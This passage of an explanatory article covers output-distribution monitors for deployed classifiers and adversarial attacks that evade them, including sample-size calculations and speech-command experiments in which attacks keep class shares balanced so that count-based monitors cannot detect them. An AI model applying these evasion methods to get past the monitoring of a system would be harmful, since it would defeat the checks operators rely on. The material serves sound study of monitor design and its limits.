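# Can Monitoring a Classifier's Output Distribution Catch Adversarial Attacks That Keep Predicted Classes Balanced?

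## What does an output-distribution monitor measure?

An output-distribution monitor compares the distribution of a classifier's recent predictions with the distribution from a reference period, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. Banks, online services and other operators of machine-learning systems run these monitors because they usually cannot check each prediction against the truth. The monitors are mainly meant to catch accidents, such as a broken data feed or a change in the kind of customer who applies for a loan. Deliberate attacks are harder to catch because an attacker may be able to choose errors that leave the classifier predicting each class as often as before.

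### Classifiers and their missing labels

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or a card payment "genuine" or "fraudulent". Most modern classifiers first compute a probability for every class. These probabilities, which add up to one, are the classifier's soft outputs, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. For example, an image classifier might give a picture 0.55 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.05 for everything else. It predicts "cat", as it would if the probability of "cat" were 0.99.

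The obvious way to check whether a classifier still works is to compare its predictions with the correct answers, or labels, but in production these tend to come late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. An example in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) shows why. A lender takes on 100 customers whose average predicted chance of default over the next year is 5%, and must wait until the year ends to compare the number of defaults with the expected five.

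Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, that corrective action can prevent some labels from ever arriving. For example, a bank that refuses a payment as fraudulent may never learn whether it was. Operators can pay people to label a sample, but Marsigli (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, lists strict labelling budgets and very low error rates among the main obstacles. When errors are rare, a small sample contains few of them. Delay alone can also make a label-based alarm useless. In a simulated mental-health application in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a detector was set to fire when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) dropped by more than 5%. When labels arrived immediately, it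 fired soon after the classifier began to degrade. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired before the simulation ended.

Predictions, by contrast, are available immediately and cost nothing extra to collect, so operators watch those.

### Attacks on one input and on a stream

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. An altered photograph usually looks the same as the original to a person. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a class the attacker picked in advance. Attackers often compute a new alteration for each input, but a universal perturbation is a single alteration that causes errors on most inputs it is added to.

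Whether a monitor detects an attack depends as much on how many inputs are altered as on how they are altered. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes and a monitor examines 1,000 predictions at a time. Each class receives about 100 predictions per window, and chance alone typically moves that count by nine or ten in either direction (the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5). An attacker who alters a single input lowers one count by one and raises another by one. No comparison of aggregates can detect that change, however serious the error. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a study of methods for detecting changes in data, likewise notes that judging a single example is anomaly detection, and that methods that compare whole samples cannot determine whether that example is abnormal.

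An attack on a stream alters many inputs, perhaps hundreds per window. It changes the class counts if some classes gain more predictions than they lose. The attack is balanced if each class gains as many predictions as it loses, so that individual predictions change but the class shares stay the same.

### From reference window to alarm

To build the simplest monitor, the operator collects predictions from a period when the classifier seemed to work well. This is the reference window, and it supplies the expected class shares, here 10% for each class. The operator then collects a current window of 1,000 predictions and counts the classes. Suppose the counts are 104, 93, 110, 98, 89, 107, 95, 112, 101 and 91. The monitor needs a single number for how far these lie from 100 each, and the standard choice is Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

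χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Oᵢ is the observed count for class i, Eᵢ is the count expected from the reference shares, and the sum runs over all classes. Dividing by Eᵢ makes a deviation of ten count more in a rare class than in a common one. In this window the squared deviations add up to 590, so χ² = 590/100 = 5.90.

A value of 5.90 is within the range expected by chance. If nothing has changed and the predictions are independent of one another, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of classes because the counts must total 1,000. Its average is then 9, and about three quarters of windows would score above 5.90. Only 5% would exceed 16.92, so an operator who sets the threshold there gets no alarm for this window.

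The calculation treats the reference shares as exactly known, which is reasonable if they come from a very large body of past predictions. A small reference window also varies by chance, so the operator needs a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues put the two sets of counts in a two-row table and calculate the expected counts from the pooled shares. If the reference had been a single window of 1,000 predictions with exactly 100 in each class, the statistic would have been 2.94 instead of 5.90, because the same change in counts is weaker evidence when the baseline is also uncertain.

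Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the reference share of class i and pᵢ is its current share. The PSI for the window above is 0.0059. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) note that when nothing has shifted, the PSI multiplied by the number of observations follows the same chi-squared distribution as Pearson's statistic in large samples. In this window the product is 5.89, almost exactly the same as Pearson's statistic.

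A third common measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. It requires values with a natural order, so it suits probabilities better than class names.

### False alarms, power and the choice of threshold

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, and its power is the probability that it raises one during an attack. A threshold of 16.92 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, which means more than one false alarm a day on average if windows are hourly. Raising the threshold to 27.88 cuts the rate to 0.1% but also lowers the monitor's power against every attack that changes the counts. Power also depends on the window size and the attack.

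Industry practice often skips this calculation. Under the usual rule for the PSI, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 is a reason to investigate and anything higher is a material change, whatever the sample size. Potgieter and colleagues tested this rule in simulations with ten equally common categories, as in the running example. With 50 observations and no change, the PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples. With 500 observations and a real shift whose true PSI was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 0.03% of samples. The second rate is low partly because the PSI settles near its true value in large samples, and 0.1 is below 0.25. But even the 0.10 threshold is lenient for windows of 1,000 predictions. If five classes rose from 100 to 131 predictions each and the other five fell to 69, the PSI would still be just under 0.10, while Pearson's statistic would be 96.

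One reason practitioners tolerate such loose limits is that in very large samples, a significance test reacts to changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.0015, though few lenders would act on the change. In real streams, inputs also arrive in related bursts, which makes the counts vary more than independent draws would. The true classes can also become more or less common without an attack (label shift), and the statistic alone does not distinguish this from an attack. These problems all favor a higher threshold, which lets an attacker shift the output distribution further without being detected.

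### What deployed services compute

Commercial services work the same way. Microsoft's guide *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* describes a service that compares the distribution of recent production values with a baseline, using a statistical test or a distance score, and notifies the user when the result passes a threshold the user has chosen. The measures for changes in a model's outputs, which the guide calls prediction drift, include the PSI, Pearson's chi-squared test and the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Microsoft recommends validation data as the baseline for outputs. By default, the current window covers one monitoring interval, so a daily monitor examines a day of predictions. A separate signal tracks accuracy, precision and recall, but only if the operator supplies the true labels.

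Google's service comes in two versions. Version 1, which has production-level support, tracks only a model's inputs. Version 2, which Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists as a preview release, also tracks outputs. Google Cloud's *Set up model monitoring* specifies that version 2 monitors the distribution of the "argmax label" for classifiers that customers build with Google's AutoML Tables tool. The argmax label is the class with the highest probability, so version 2 monitors class shares. One of its distance measures is the largest change in any single share, and the sample configuration on the set-up page puts the alarm threshold at 0.1, though operators can choose another value. In the running example, a class could vanish from the predictions, with its 100 inputs spread evenly over the other nine classes, and the largest change would be exactly 0.1, which does not exceed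 the threshold. Pearson's statistic for that window would be about 111.

There is little public evidence on how well deployed monitors work. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. The review also distinguishes prediction drift from the loss of accuracy that operators want to detect. Operators can observe a shift in the outputs without labels, but the shift does not establish that accuracy has fallen.

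### What a monitor can record

Class counts are the least informative record a monitor can keep. They include only the predicted class, so an image classified as "cat" with probability 0.55 counts the same as one with probability 0.99. A monitor that stores soft outputs, the probabilities themselves, keeps this difference and can detect a fall in the classifier's confidence even when no predicted class changes. Activations, the numbers that the network's internal layers compute, hold more information still, and the inputs hold the most, including details the classifier ignores.

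True labels add information that the inputs and the other records lack. Solozobov tested four label-free monitors on 1.37 million loans, covering scores, input features, the spread of the predicted probabilities and confidence. When the experiment changed only the loan outcomes, all four monitors registered exactly zero change, because none of them uses outcomes as input. An adversarial attack, by contrast, alters the inputs and so leaves some trace in them.

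Recording more numbers per input does not necessarily make a monitor more powerful. Rabanser and colleagues point out that general-purpose two-sample tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, against ten for the soft outputs and one for the predicted class. Running several tests also makes each one less sensitive if the overall false-alarm rate is to stay the same. An operator who tests each of ten soft outputs separately can guarantee an overall rate at or below 5% by holding each test to 0.5%.

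No test can recover the information that a less detailed record loses. The network computes activations from inputs, soft outputs from activations and the predicted class from soft outputs, and at each step many different values can lead to the same result. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so do the distributions of everything computed from them, but the inputs can also shift without changing those later distributions. Rabanser and colleagues call it trivial to construct cases in which the inputs shift while the less detailed record keeps its distribution. They supposed that such cases would be exceedingly rare without an adversary, and said explicitly that they were not offering their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

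## Which attacks change the class counts, and how many predictions reveal them?

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proved that class counts, though crude, reliably reveal label shift with enough predictions. Label shift is a change in how common the true classes are. The proof is the best theoretical argument for output monitoring, but it relies on an assumption that adversarial attacks violate.

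### Black-box shift detection

Lipton and colleagues begin with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers train it in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for several months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of cases. In January it predicts pneumonia in 5% of cases. The classifier hasn't changed, so something about the patients has, but nobody has yet checked the new diagnoses.

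Write p for probabilities in the reference period and q for current ones, x for an input, y for its true class and ŷ for the predicted class. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. Inputs within each class have not changed: q(x|y) = p(x|y). X-rays of pneumonia patients look the same in January as they did in August.
2. Every class that occurs now also occurred in the reference period.
3. The classifier's confusion matrix C, a table of how often it predicts each class for inputs of each true class, is invertible. An operator can then work backwards from predicted shares to true shares.

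The classifier is a fixed function of its input. If the inputs within a class have not changed, neither has the mix of predictions for that class, so q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Adding up over the true classes gives the current predicted shares:

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The predicted shares change between the two periods exactly when the true shares do. In both periods, the predicted shares equal the same matrix C times the true shares, so if the true shares stay the same, the predicted shares do too. Because C has an inverse, the true shares must also stay the same if the predicted shares do.

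The classifier does not have to be accurate. Suppose it flags 90% of pneumonia patients and 1% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients has pneumonia, the predicted share is 0.01 + 0.89π, which is different for every π, so a predicted share of 5.45% means that π is 5%. A classifier that flagged 90% of both groups would always predict 90%, and its confusion matrix would not be invertible. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), a recent extension of the method, also requires an invertible matrix.

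Lipton and colleagues simulated label shift in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing some of the fives from one of two samples, then compared the classifier's outputs on the two. When half of the fives were removed, this test had more power than a leading test that compared the images themselves, and nearly as much as one that used the true labels. Its power increased as the classifier improved.

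### The assumption an attack breaks

An adversarial attack violates the first assumption because it changes what the inputs within a class look like without changing their true class. This changes the confusion matrix, but the operator has only the old one.

Suppose the pneumonia classifier sees 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have the disease. It normally flags 450 of those and 95 of the healthy patients, 545 in all. An attacker then alters 200 X-rays so that the classifier misses another 100 sick patients and flags another 100 healthy ones, which leaves the total at 545. The operator applies the old confusion matrix and correctly concludes that 5% of patients have pneumonia, but the classifier now misses 150 cases instead of 50.

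Lipton and colleagues point out that a shift in the class shares too large to be due to chance is evidence that the inputs have changed, even when the three assumptions fail.

### Dominant labels

Many attacks change the class counts without being designed to, because their errors fall mostly in a few classes. The best-documented cases are universal perturbations, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). One perturbation made for GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed the predicted class of roughly 80% of images. The researchers drew an arrow from each class to the class that received most of its altered images. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most pointed to the same label, which they called a "dominant label". They had designed their algorithm only to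 change predictions, not to favor any class.

*FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) measured the effect for a stronger universal perturbation on nine ImageNet networks. The last three networks in the table are vision transformers, a newer design than the other six. A single class normally receives about 0.1% of predictions.

| Network | Fooling rate | Share of the most common class | Share of the five most common |
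|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| VGG16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| VGG19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| ResNet50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 81.1% |

If an attacker adds such a perturbation to every input, a monitor needs very few predictions to detect the attack. Among windows of ten ordinary images from 1,000 equally common classes, about one in 8,000 has three or more predictions in the same class. When AlexNet is attacked, about three in four windows do, even though AlexNet has the lowest dominance in the table. The perturbation changes nearly all of AlexNet's predictions, but only about a third end up in the top class, so a high fooling rate does not require extreme dominance.

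Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a push in almost any direction tends to end in one of them. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence against this. Its perturbation made VGG16 classify 90.1% of all images as "brain coral". If that class filled most of the space, random noise should also turn many images into brain coral. Noise changed 42.7% of predictions, but the network classified only 0.1% of the images as brain coral. The test depends on the assumption that a class's share of the errors is proportional to the size of its region, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had not claimed. In a second experiment, which does not need that assumption, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations from images of just one class, and the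 dominant label changed when they chose a different class.

They proposed instead that the perturbation acts as a strong signal of its own and outweighs the image. When they gave the network the perturbation alone, its class scores closely matched its average scores for the altered images. The results of Ye and colleagues agree with this, since in all nine networks the most commonly predicted class under attack was the one the network assigned to the perturbation alone.

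This explanation implies that any attack that adds the same strong signal to many inputs will tend to unbalance the counts. The effect also occurs in audio. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found dominant classes in speech commands, and when they barred the algorithm from using the usual ones, other classes became dominant. Targeted universal perturbations are designed to push inputs towards one class, and Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, observe that untargeted ones generally push most inputs towards a single class as well.

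More recent measurements mostly follow the pattern. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) attacked ResNet50 with one small image filter, which alters each image differently. With a weak filter, 39.1% of the successful attacks ended in the class "window screen". With a stronger one, 20.1% ended in "swing" and 10.4% in "mountain bike". The shares of all predictions are lower because some attacks fail, but even if only half succeeded, "window screen" would receive about 20% of predictions, about 200 times its normal share.

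Backdoor attacks can also concentrate errors in one class. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a classifier's training so that a hidden trigger in an input later causes a mistake. *CUBA* (2025) reports that an earlier backdoor method, meant to cause errors of any kind, sent 890 of 1,000 test images to the same wrong class. All 1,000 images came from one true class, so the test does not show whether images from other classes would also have been assigned to that same wrong class.

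*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a universal perturbation for models that analyse tissue samples. It cut one model's accuracy on nine tissue types from 97% to 12%, but the probabilities had no consistent peak at any one wrong class and were spread more evenly across the wrong classes. This may be because the attack disrupts the model's internal representation of the image instead of targeting its final scores. The dominance of one wrong class is therefore a strong tendency with exceptions. The paper describes probabilities for example images, not the number of predictions per class, so it doesn't show that the class counts stayed the same. Even evenly spread errors would change the counts if some classes were more common than others to begin with.

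### The sample-size calculation

An attacker who alters only a small part of the stream is harder to detect. Return to the running example of ten equally common classes. Suppose the attacker picks a fraction a of the inputs at random and forces them all into one class. That class's share rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9a, since a tenth of the chosen inputs would have gone there anyway. Each of the other nine shares falls to 0.1 − 0.1a. Pearson's formula, applied to these shares, gives

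(0.9a)² / 0.1 + 9 × (0.1a)² / 0.1 = 9a²

This is the noncentrality per prediction, or roughly how much each prediction adds to the chi-squared statistic, on average, beyond what chance produces. Over n predictions it comes to 9na². A test with nine degrees of freedom and a 5% false-alarm rate needs a total noncentrality of 15.65 to reach 80% power. The required number of predictions is therefore

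n = 15.65 / (9a²) ≈ 1.74 / a²

An attack on 10% of inputs takes about 174 predictions to detect, an attack on 5% about 696, and an attack on 1% about 17,400. The number grows with the inverse square of the attacked fraction, a, because the attack shifts a class's count in proportion to the number of predictions, n, while chance variation in that count grows only with the square root of n.

In a window of 1,000 predictions, the monitor has an 80% chance of detecting an attack that forces about 42 inputs into one class. If the attacker forces only ten, the expected count for that class rises by nine, about one standard deviation, and the monitor raises an alarm in about 8% of windows, compared with 5% when there is no attack. The operator could pool successive windows, but an 80% chance of detecting an attack at this lower rate requires about 17,400 predictions, which would take more than 17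 hours to collect at 1,000 an hour.

A slow attacker also alters more inputs in total before an alarm is likely. An attacker who alters 1% of inputs has altered about 174 by then, compared with about 17 for one who alters 10%.

Three other things change the numbers:

- **False alarms.** An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 5% needs about 320 predictions for the 10% attack and 32,000 for the 1% attack.
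- **Incomplete dominance.** If a perturbation forces half of the altered inputs into one class and leaves the rest in their usual proportions, an attack on 10% of inputs counts as a = 5% and takes 696 predictions to detect.
- **The attacker's choice of class.** If the chosen class has a reference share s, the noncentrality per prediction is a²(1 − s)/s. With ten classes, forcing 10% of inputs into one that already receives half of all predictions takes about 1,565 predictions to detect, nine times as many as in the running example.

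### Natural changes in class frequency

These figures assume that class shares would stay constant without an attack, but in real streams they seldom do. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) gives the examples of diagnoses that vary by season and location, fraud patterns that shift, and social media posts that follow trending topics. The pneumonia classifier's jump from 0.1% to 5% would set off any well-designed monitor, but an outbreak could have caused it.

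Collecting more predictions does not remove this kind of variation. Suppose a class makes up 10% of inputs on average, but its true share differs from window to window with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The variance of its observed share is then

0.09 / n + 0.01²

The first term comes from sampling and shrinks as the window grows, but the second stays the same. If the operator sets the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%, a monitor that watches only this class needs about the following number of predictions for 80% power:

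| Inputs forced into the class | Constant class frequency | Frequency varies by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 97 |
| 5% | 349 | 570 |
| 4% | 545 | 1,380 |
| 3% | 969 | no number is enough |
| 1% | 8,720 | no number is enough |

The numbers in the middle column are about half those for the ten-class test because the operator is assumed to know which class the attacker will choose. With natural variation, detection never reaches 80% power for an attack on less than about 3.1% of inputs, however large the window. A longer window averages out brief swings, but not slow trends. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in estimating class frequencies from a trailing window, where looking further back reduces sampling error but makes the estimate less current.

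Many operators use fixed thresholds loose enough to miss some attacks that change the class counts. In the running example, an attacker can force up to 11% of inputs into one class without crossing Google's sample threshold, except by chance. The PSI reaches the banks' lower threshold of 0.10 when the attacker forces about 12.5% of inputs into one class, and their upper threshold of 0.25 at about 21%.

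Black-box shift detection cannot distinguish an attack from a natural change either. Because the confusion matrix is invertible, any set of predicted shares corresponds to exactly one set of estimated true shares. If those estimates are plausible, an unbalanced attack produces the same class counts as a genuine change in how common the classes are. Only an extreme attack can be told apart from such a change. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time for each of ten classes. Apart from sampling error, no mix of genuine inputs can push the predicted share of one class above 90%, so if a class received 93% of predictions, the estimates for some other classes would be negative. Sampling error can also produce negative estimates for rare classes, and the correction procedure of Lipton and colleagues replaces negative estimates with zero, so an operator who doesn't check the raw estimates would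 miss this sign of an attack.

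## Can an attack fool a classifier and leave its class counts unchanged?

An attack can fool a classifier without changing its class counts if each class gains as many predictions as it loses. When the gains and losses match exactly and the inputs are independent, a monitor that records only predicted classes is no more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than at normal times. Researchers have come close to an exact match with speech commands, but their attacks left a slight imbalance, and its size determines how many predictions an operator needs to detect them.

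### Why class counts cannot reveal a balanced attack

Let pᵢ be the normal share of predictions that go to class i. The effect of an attack can be written as a transition matrix T, a table whose entry t(i,j) is the probability that an input normally predicted as class i is predicted as class j under attack. Each row adds up to one, and the diagonal entries t(i,i) are the probabilities that a prediction stays the same. The share of class j during the attack is then

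(pT)ⱼ = Σ pᵢ t(i,j)

where the sum runs over all classes i. The attack is balanced when pT = p.

Suppose the inputs are independent and the attacker alters each one without regard to the others. The n predictions in a window are then independent draws from the shares p in normal operation and from pT during an attack. If pT = p, every possible sequence of predictions is equally likely in both cases. A monitor's alarm depends only on that sequence, so the probability of an alarm is also the same, and the monitor's power equals its false-alarm rate. If it raises false alarms in 5% of normal windows, it will also raise alarms in 5% of attacked windows.

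This argument also applies to the population stability index, to tests that accumulate evidence over months, and to any other test of the predicted classes. Larger windows don't help either, because the predictions follow the same distribution p with or without an attack.

Lipton and colleagues' black-box shift detection fails for the same reason. As Rabanser and colleagues explain, it checks only whether the distributions of the classifier's outputs differ. In this case they do not differ.

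In the running example of ten equally common classes, suppose the classifier is always right until an attack makes it label class 1 as class 2, class 2 as class 3, and so on, with class 10 labelled as class 1. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero, but each class still receives 10% of predictions on average. The window with counts of 104, 93, 110, 98, 89, 107, 95, 112, 101 and 91 becomes 91, 104, 93, 110, 98, 89, 107, 95, 112 and 101. Pearson's statistic is still 5.90, because the ten counts are the same and the expected count is 100 for every class.

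A less accurate classifier would do slightly better under this attack, because the attack would turn a few of its existing mistakes into correct answers. If it were normally right 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, its accuracy would fall to about 1.1%.

The example works because the classes are equally common. If their shares alternated between 11% and 9%, shifting every prediction to the next class would swap the high and low shares, and Pearson's test would have an 80% chance of detecting the attack after about 390 predictions. An attacker would then need a different transition matrix to keep the class counts unchanged.

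### How many predictions a balanced attack can change

As long as no class receives more than half of all predictions, a balanced attack can in principle change every one of them. We can draw the classes as arcs around a circle, with the length of each arc equal to the class's share of predictions. The attack then moves each prediction to the class at the directly opposite point on the circle. No arc is longer than half the circle, so apart from the boundaries, no point has an opposite in its own class, and every prediction changes. Rotating the circle preserves arc lengths, so each class receives exactly as many predictions as before.

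The table applies this to 1,000 predictions in three classes with shares of 40%, 35% and 25%.

| Normal prediction | Becomes A | Becomes B | Becomes C | Normal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| B | 250 | 0 | 100 | 350 |
| C | 150 | 100 | 0 | 250 |
| Total under attack | 400 | 350 | 250 | 1,000 |

The situation is different when one class has more than half the predictions. Call its share p_max. Every prediction that leaves this class needs a replacement from another class, and the other classes together hold only 1 − p_max. The attack can therefore remove at most 1 − p_max from the largest class, and it obviously can't remove more than 1 − p_max from the others. The most it can change is

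2(1 − p_max)

An attacker reaches this limit by exchanging everything outside the largest class for an equal number of predictions inside it.

If 95% of predictions fall in one class and 5% in another, an attack that keeps those shares unchanged can change at most 10% of predictions. A classifier that was always right before the attack would still be right at least 90% of the time. In a payment stream where the classifier flags one transaction in 1,000, the attack can change at most 0.2% of predictions.

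These low limits protect overall accuracy but not the rare class. The pneumonia classifier in the earlier example flags 545 of 10,000 patients, so a balanced attack can change at most 1,090 predictions, or 10.9%. An attack of that size would clear all 545 flagged patients and flag 545 others in their place.

The limit also assumes that the attacker can move any input into any class. In practice some changes aren't possible, and those the attacker does make must form closed loops to keep the class counts unchanged. Inputs moved from A to B can be offset by an equal number moved from B to A, or by equal numbers moved from B to C and from C to A. If an attacker can turn "stop" into "go" but can't turn anything into "stop", every successful attack on a "stop" input lowers that class's count, so a perfectly balanced attack can't change any "stop" predictions.

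### Streams with order, sources and hours

In video, each frame closely resembles the one before it, so the predictions are not independent. Suppose the true class changes between successive frames 2% of the time, the classifier is accurate, and its ten classes are equally common overall. An attack that picks one of the nine wrong classes at random for every frame keeps the class counts balanced. But two successive frames of the same object get different labels eight times out of nine, so the predicted class changes between about 89% of successive frames instead of 2%. A monitor that counts these changes would need only a few frames to detect the attack.

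Shifting every prediction to the next class avoids this problem, since a run of frames labelled "class 1" becomes an equally long run labelled "class 2". The monitor could also count which class follows which. If class 5 often follows class 1 in normal footage, the attack makes class 6 often follow class 2, which is suspicious if that sequence is normally rare. To evade such a monitor, an attack has to preserve the frequencies of sequences as well as those of single classes.

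An attack can also leave the total class counts unchanged while changing the counts for each source of images. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images from each of two roadside cameras. It normally finds 80 cars and 20 trucks in the first camera's images, and 20 cars and 80 trucks in the second's. If an attack makes it call every car a truck and every truck a car, the combined counts stay at 100 each, but the first camera's car count falls from 80 to 20 and the second's rises from 20 to 80.

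If the operator counts each camera's predictions separately, the attacker has to keep the class counts unchanged at each camera. The most common class at each camera has a share of 80%, so the attacker can change at most 2(1 − 0.8) = 40% of the predictions there, compared with 100% under combined counts. For any division of the stream, the overall limit is the average of the parts' limits, weighted by their size. Separate counting works best when the parts differ in their usual mix of classes. If cars and trucks were normally equally common at both cameras, it would leave the limit at 100%.

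An attack can also change hourly class counts while leaving the daily counts unchanged. Suppose an attacker moves 50 predictions an hour from class 1 to class 2 all morning, and 50 an hour from class 2 to class 1 all afternoon. With 1,000 predictions an hour, Pearson's test would detect the attack in more than 99% of hourly windows.

Dividing the counts slows detection, since each part has fewer predictions and the operator runs more tests. An operator who tests each of ten regions at 0.5%, to keep the overall false-alarm rate within 5%, needs about 260 predictions from a region to detect an unbalanced attack that forces 10% of that region's inputs into a single class. A single test at 5% needs 174, and each region may supply only a tenth of the stream. However, dividing the counts lets the operator detect a local attack that would be too diluted to show in the total. An attacker who knows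 how the operator divides the stream and which part each input belongs to can still balance every part within its own limit.

### The speech-command experiments

Proving that balanced attacks are invisible doesn't show that anyone can carry one out. The best evidence on whether anyone can comes from Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*. They first ran four standard attack algorithms on a classifier of spoken commands, and all four changed the class shares considerably. Different algorithms sometimes produced similar changes, which could make an attack easier to recognise. The researchers then asked whether an attacker could choose the class shares in advance, including the shares the classifier normally produces.

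The classifier was a neural network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes: ten commands such as "yes", "left" and "stop", one class for silence and one for unknown words. Each class had the same number of recordings in the experiments. The transition matrix T is the solution to a linear program, a problem of finding the lowest or highest value of a sum under linear constraints. The main constraint is pT = p̃, where p̃ is the class shares the attacker wants. The program minimises the diagonal of T so that as few predictions as possible stay the same. Setting p̃ = p gives a balanced attack.

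An attack can't turn every recording into every class without exceeding the distortion limit, which caps the size of the alteration. If the matrix specifies a class that the attack can't reach within this limit, the attack has to use another class, and the actual class shares differ from the intended ones.

Vadillo and colleagues compared four methods that handle this problem differently:

- "Shares only" ignores which classes are reachable and uses just the normal class shares.
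- "Ceilings" discourages the matrix from using any change more often than it succeeded in a sample of recordings.
- "Rescaled" starts from the table of changes that succeeded in the sample and adjusts it to fit the intended shares.
- "Reachable sets" takes account of which combinations of classes each recording can reach.

All four used an existing algorithm called DeepFool as their underlying attack. The researchers worked out each matrix from 6,000 recordings and tested it on another 6,000, then repeated this with 50 random splits of the data.

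When the target was the normal distribution, all four methods kept the class shares very close to it and fooled the classifier on nearly as many recordings as the underlying attack could. "Rescaled" was the most accurate and "shares only" the least. The match was closest at the lowest distortion limits, but only because the attack failed on most recordings and left their predictions unchanged. At the highest limits, the shares were still close to normal even though the attack changed almost every prediction.

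The researchers also tried 100 target distributions drawn at random from all possible sets of shares. These are much harder to produce than the normal one. In a random set of 12 shares, the largest averages about 26% and the smallest about 0.7%, compared with the normal 8.3%. The table gives the average fooling rates for these targets, and the last column gives the highest rate the underlying attack could achieve.

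| Distortion limit | Shares only | Ceilings | Rescaled | Reachable sets | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.01 | 62.4% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| 0.15 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 87.8% | 94.7% | 94.9% |

Three of the methods controlled the class shares with almost no drop in how often they fooled the classifier. "Rescaled" matched the targets best, but its success rate fell by about seven percentage points at the highest limit. Even at that limit, the alterations were quiet, peaking on average 54.6 decibels below the recording's peak. Earlier work on attacks against speech systems had accepted anything below −32 decibels.

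Reachability mattered most when the distortion limit was low. A stricter version of "ceilings" limited each change in the matrix to at most the rate at which it had succeeded in the sample. At limits of 0.0025 and below, this version never found a matrix that would produce the random targets. It found one in 67.9% of trials at a limit of 0.01 and in 99.9% at 0.05. A balanced attack always has a valid matrix, because leaving every prediction alone satisfies pT = p. With a low limit, the attacker can still keep the counts unchanged but can change fewer predictions.

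Three attack algorithms other than DeepFool gave comparable results, though the choice of method mattered more for an algorithm that could reach only a few classes. At a distortion limit of 0.01, the methods also remained effective when the researchers computed the matrix from 50 recordings per class instead of 500.

The experiments favor the attacker in some ways. The classes are equally common, so the 2(1 − p_max) limit doesn't apply, and Vadillo and colleagues leave highly unbalanced classification problems to future work. The attacker also chooses a separate alteration for each recording after finding out which classes the classifier can be made to assign to it. This requires control over individual inputs and many attempts on the classifier or a good copy of it. Keeping the class counts balanced hides the attack only in the aggregate, and the researchers note in a footnote that individual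 inputs become no harder to detect, since that depends on the underlying attack.

### How imperfect balance leaks

The proof of invisibility requires pT to equal p exactly, and no experiment achieves that. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

D = Σ p̃ᵢ ln(p̃ᵢ / pᵢ)

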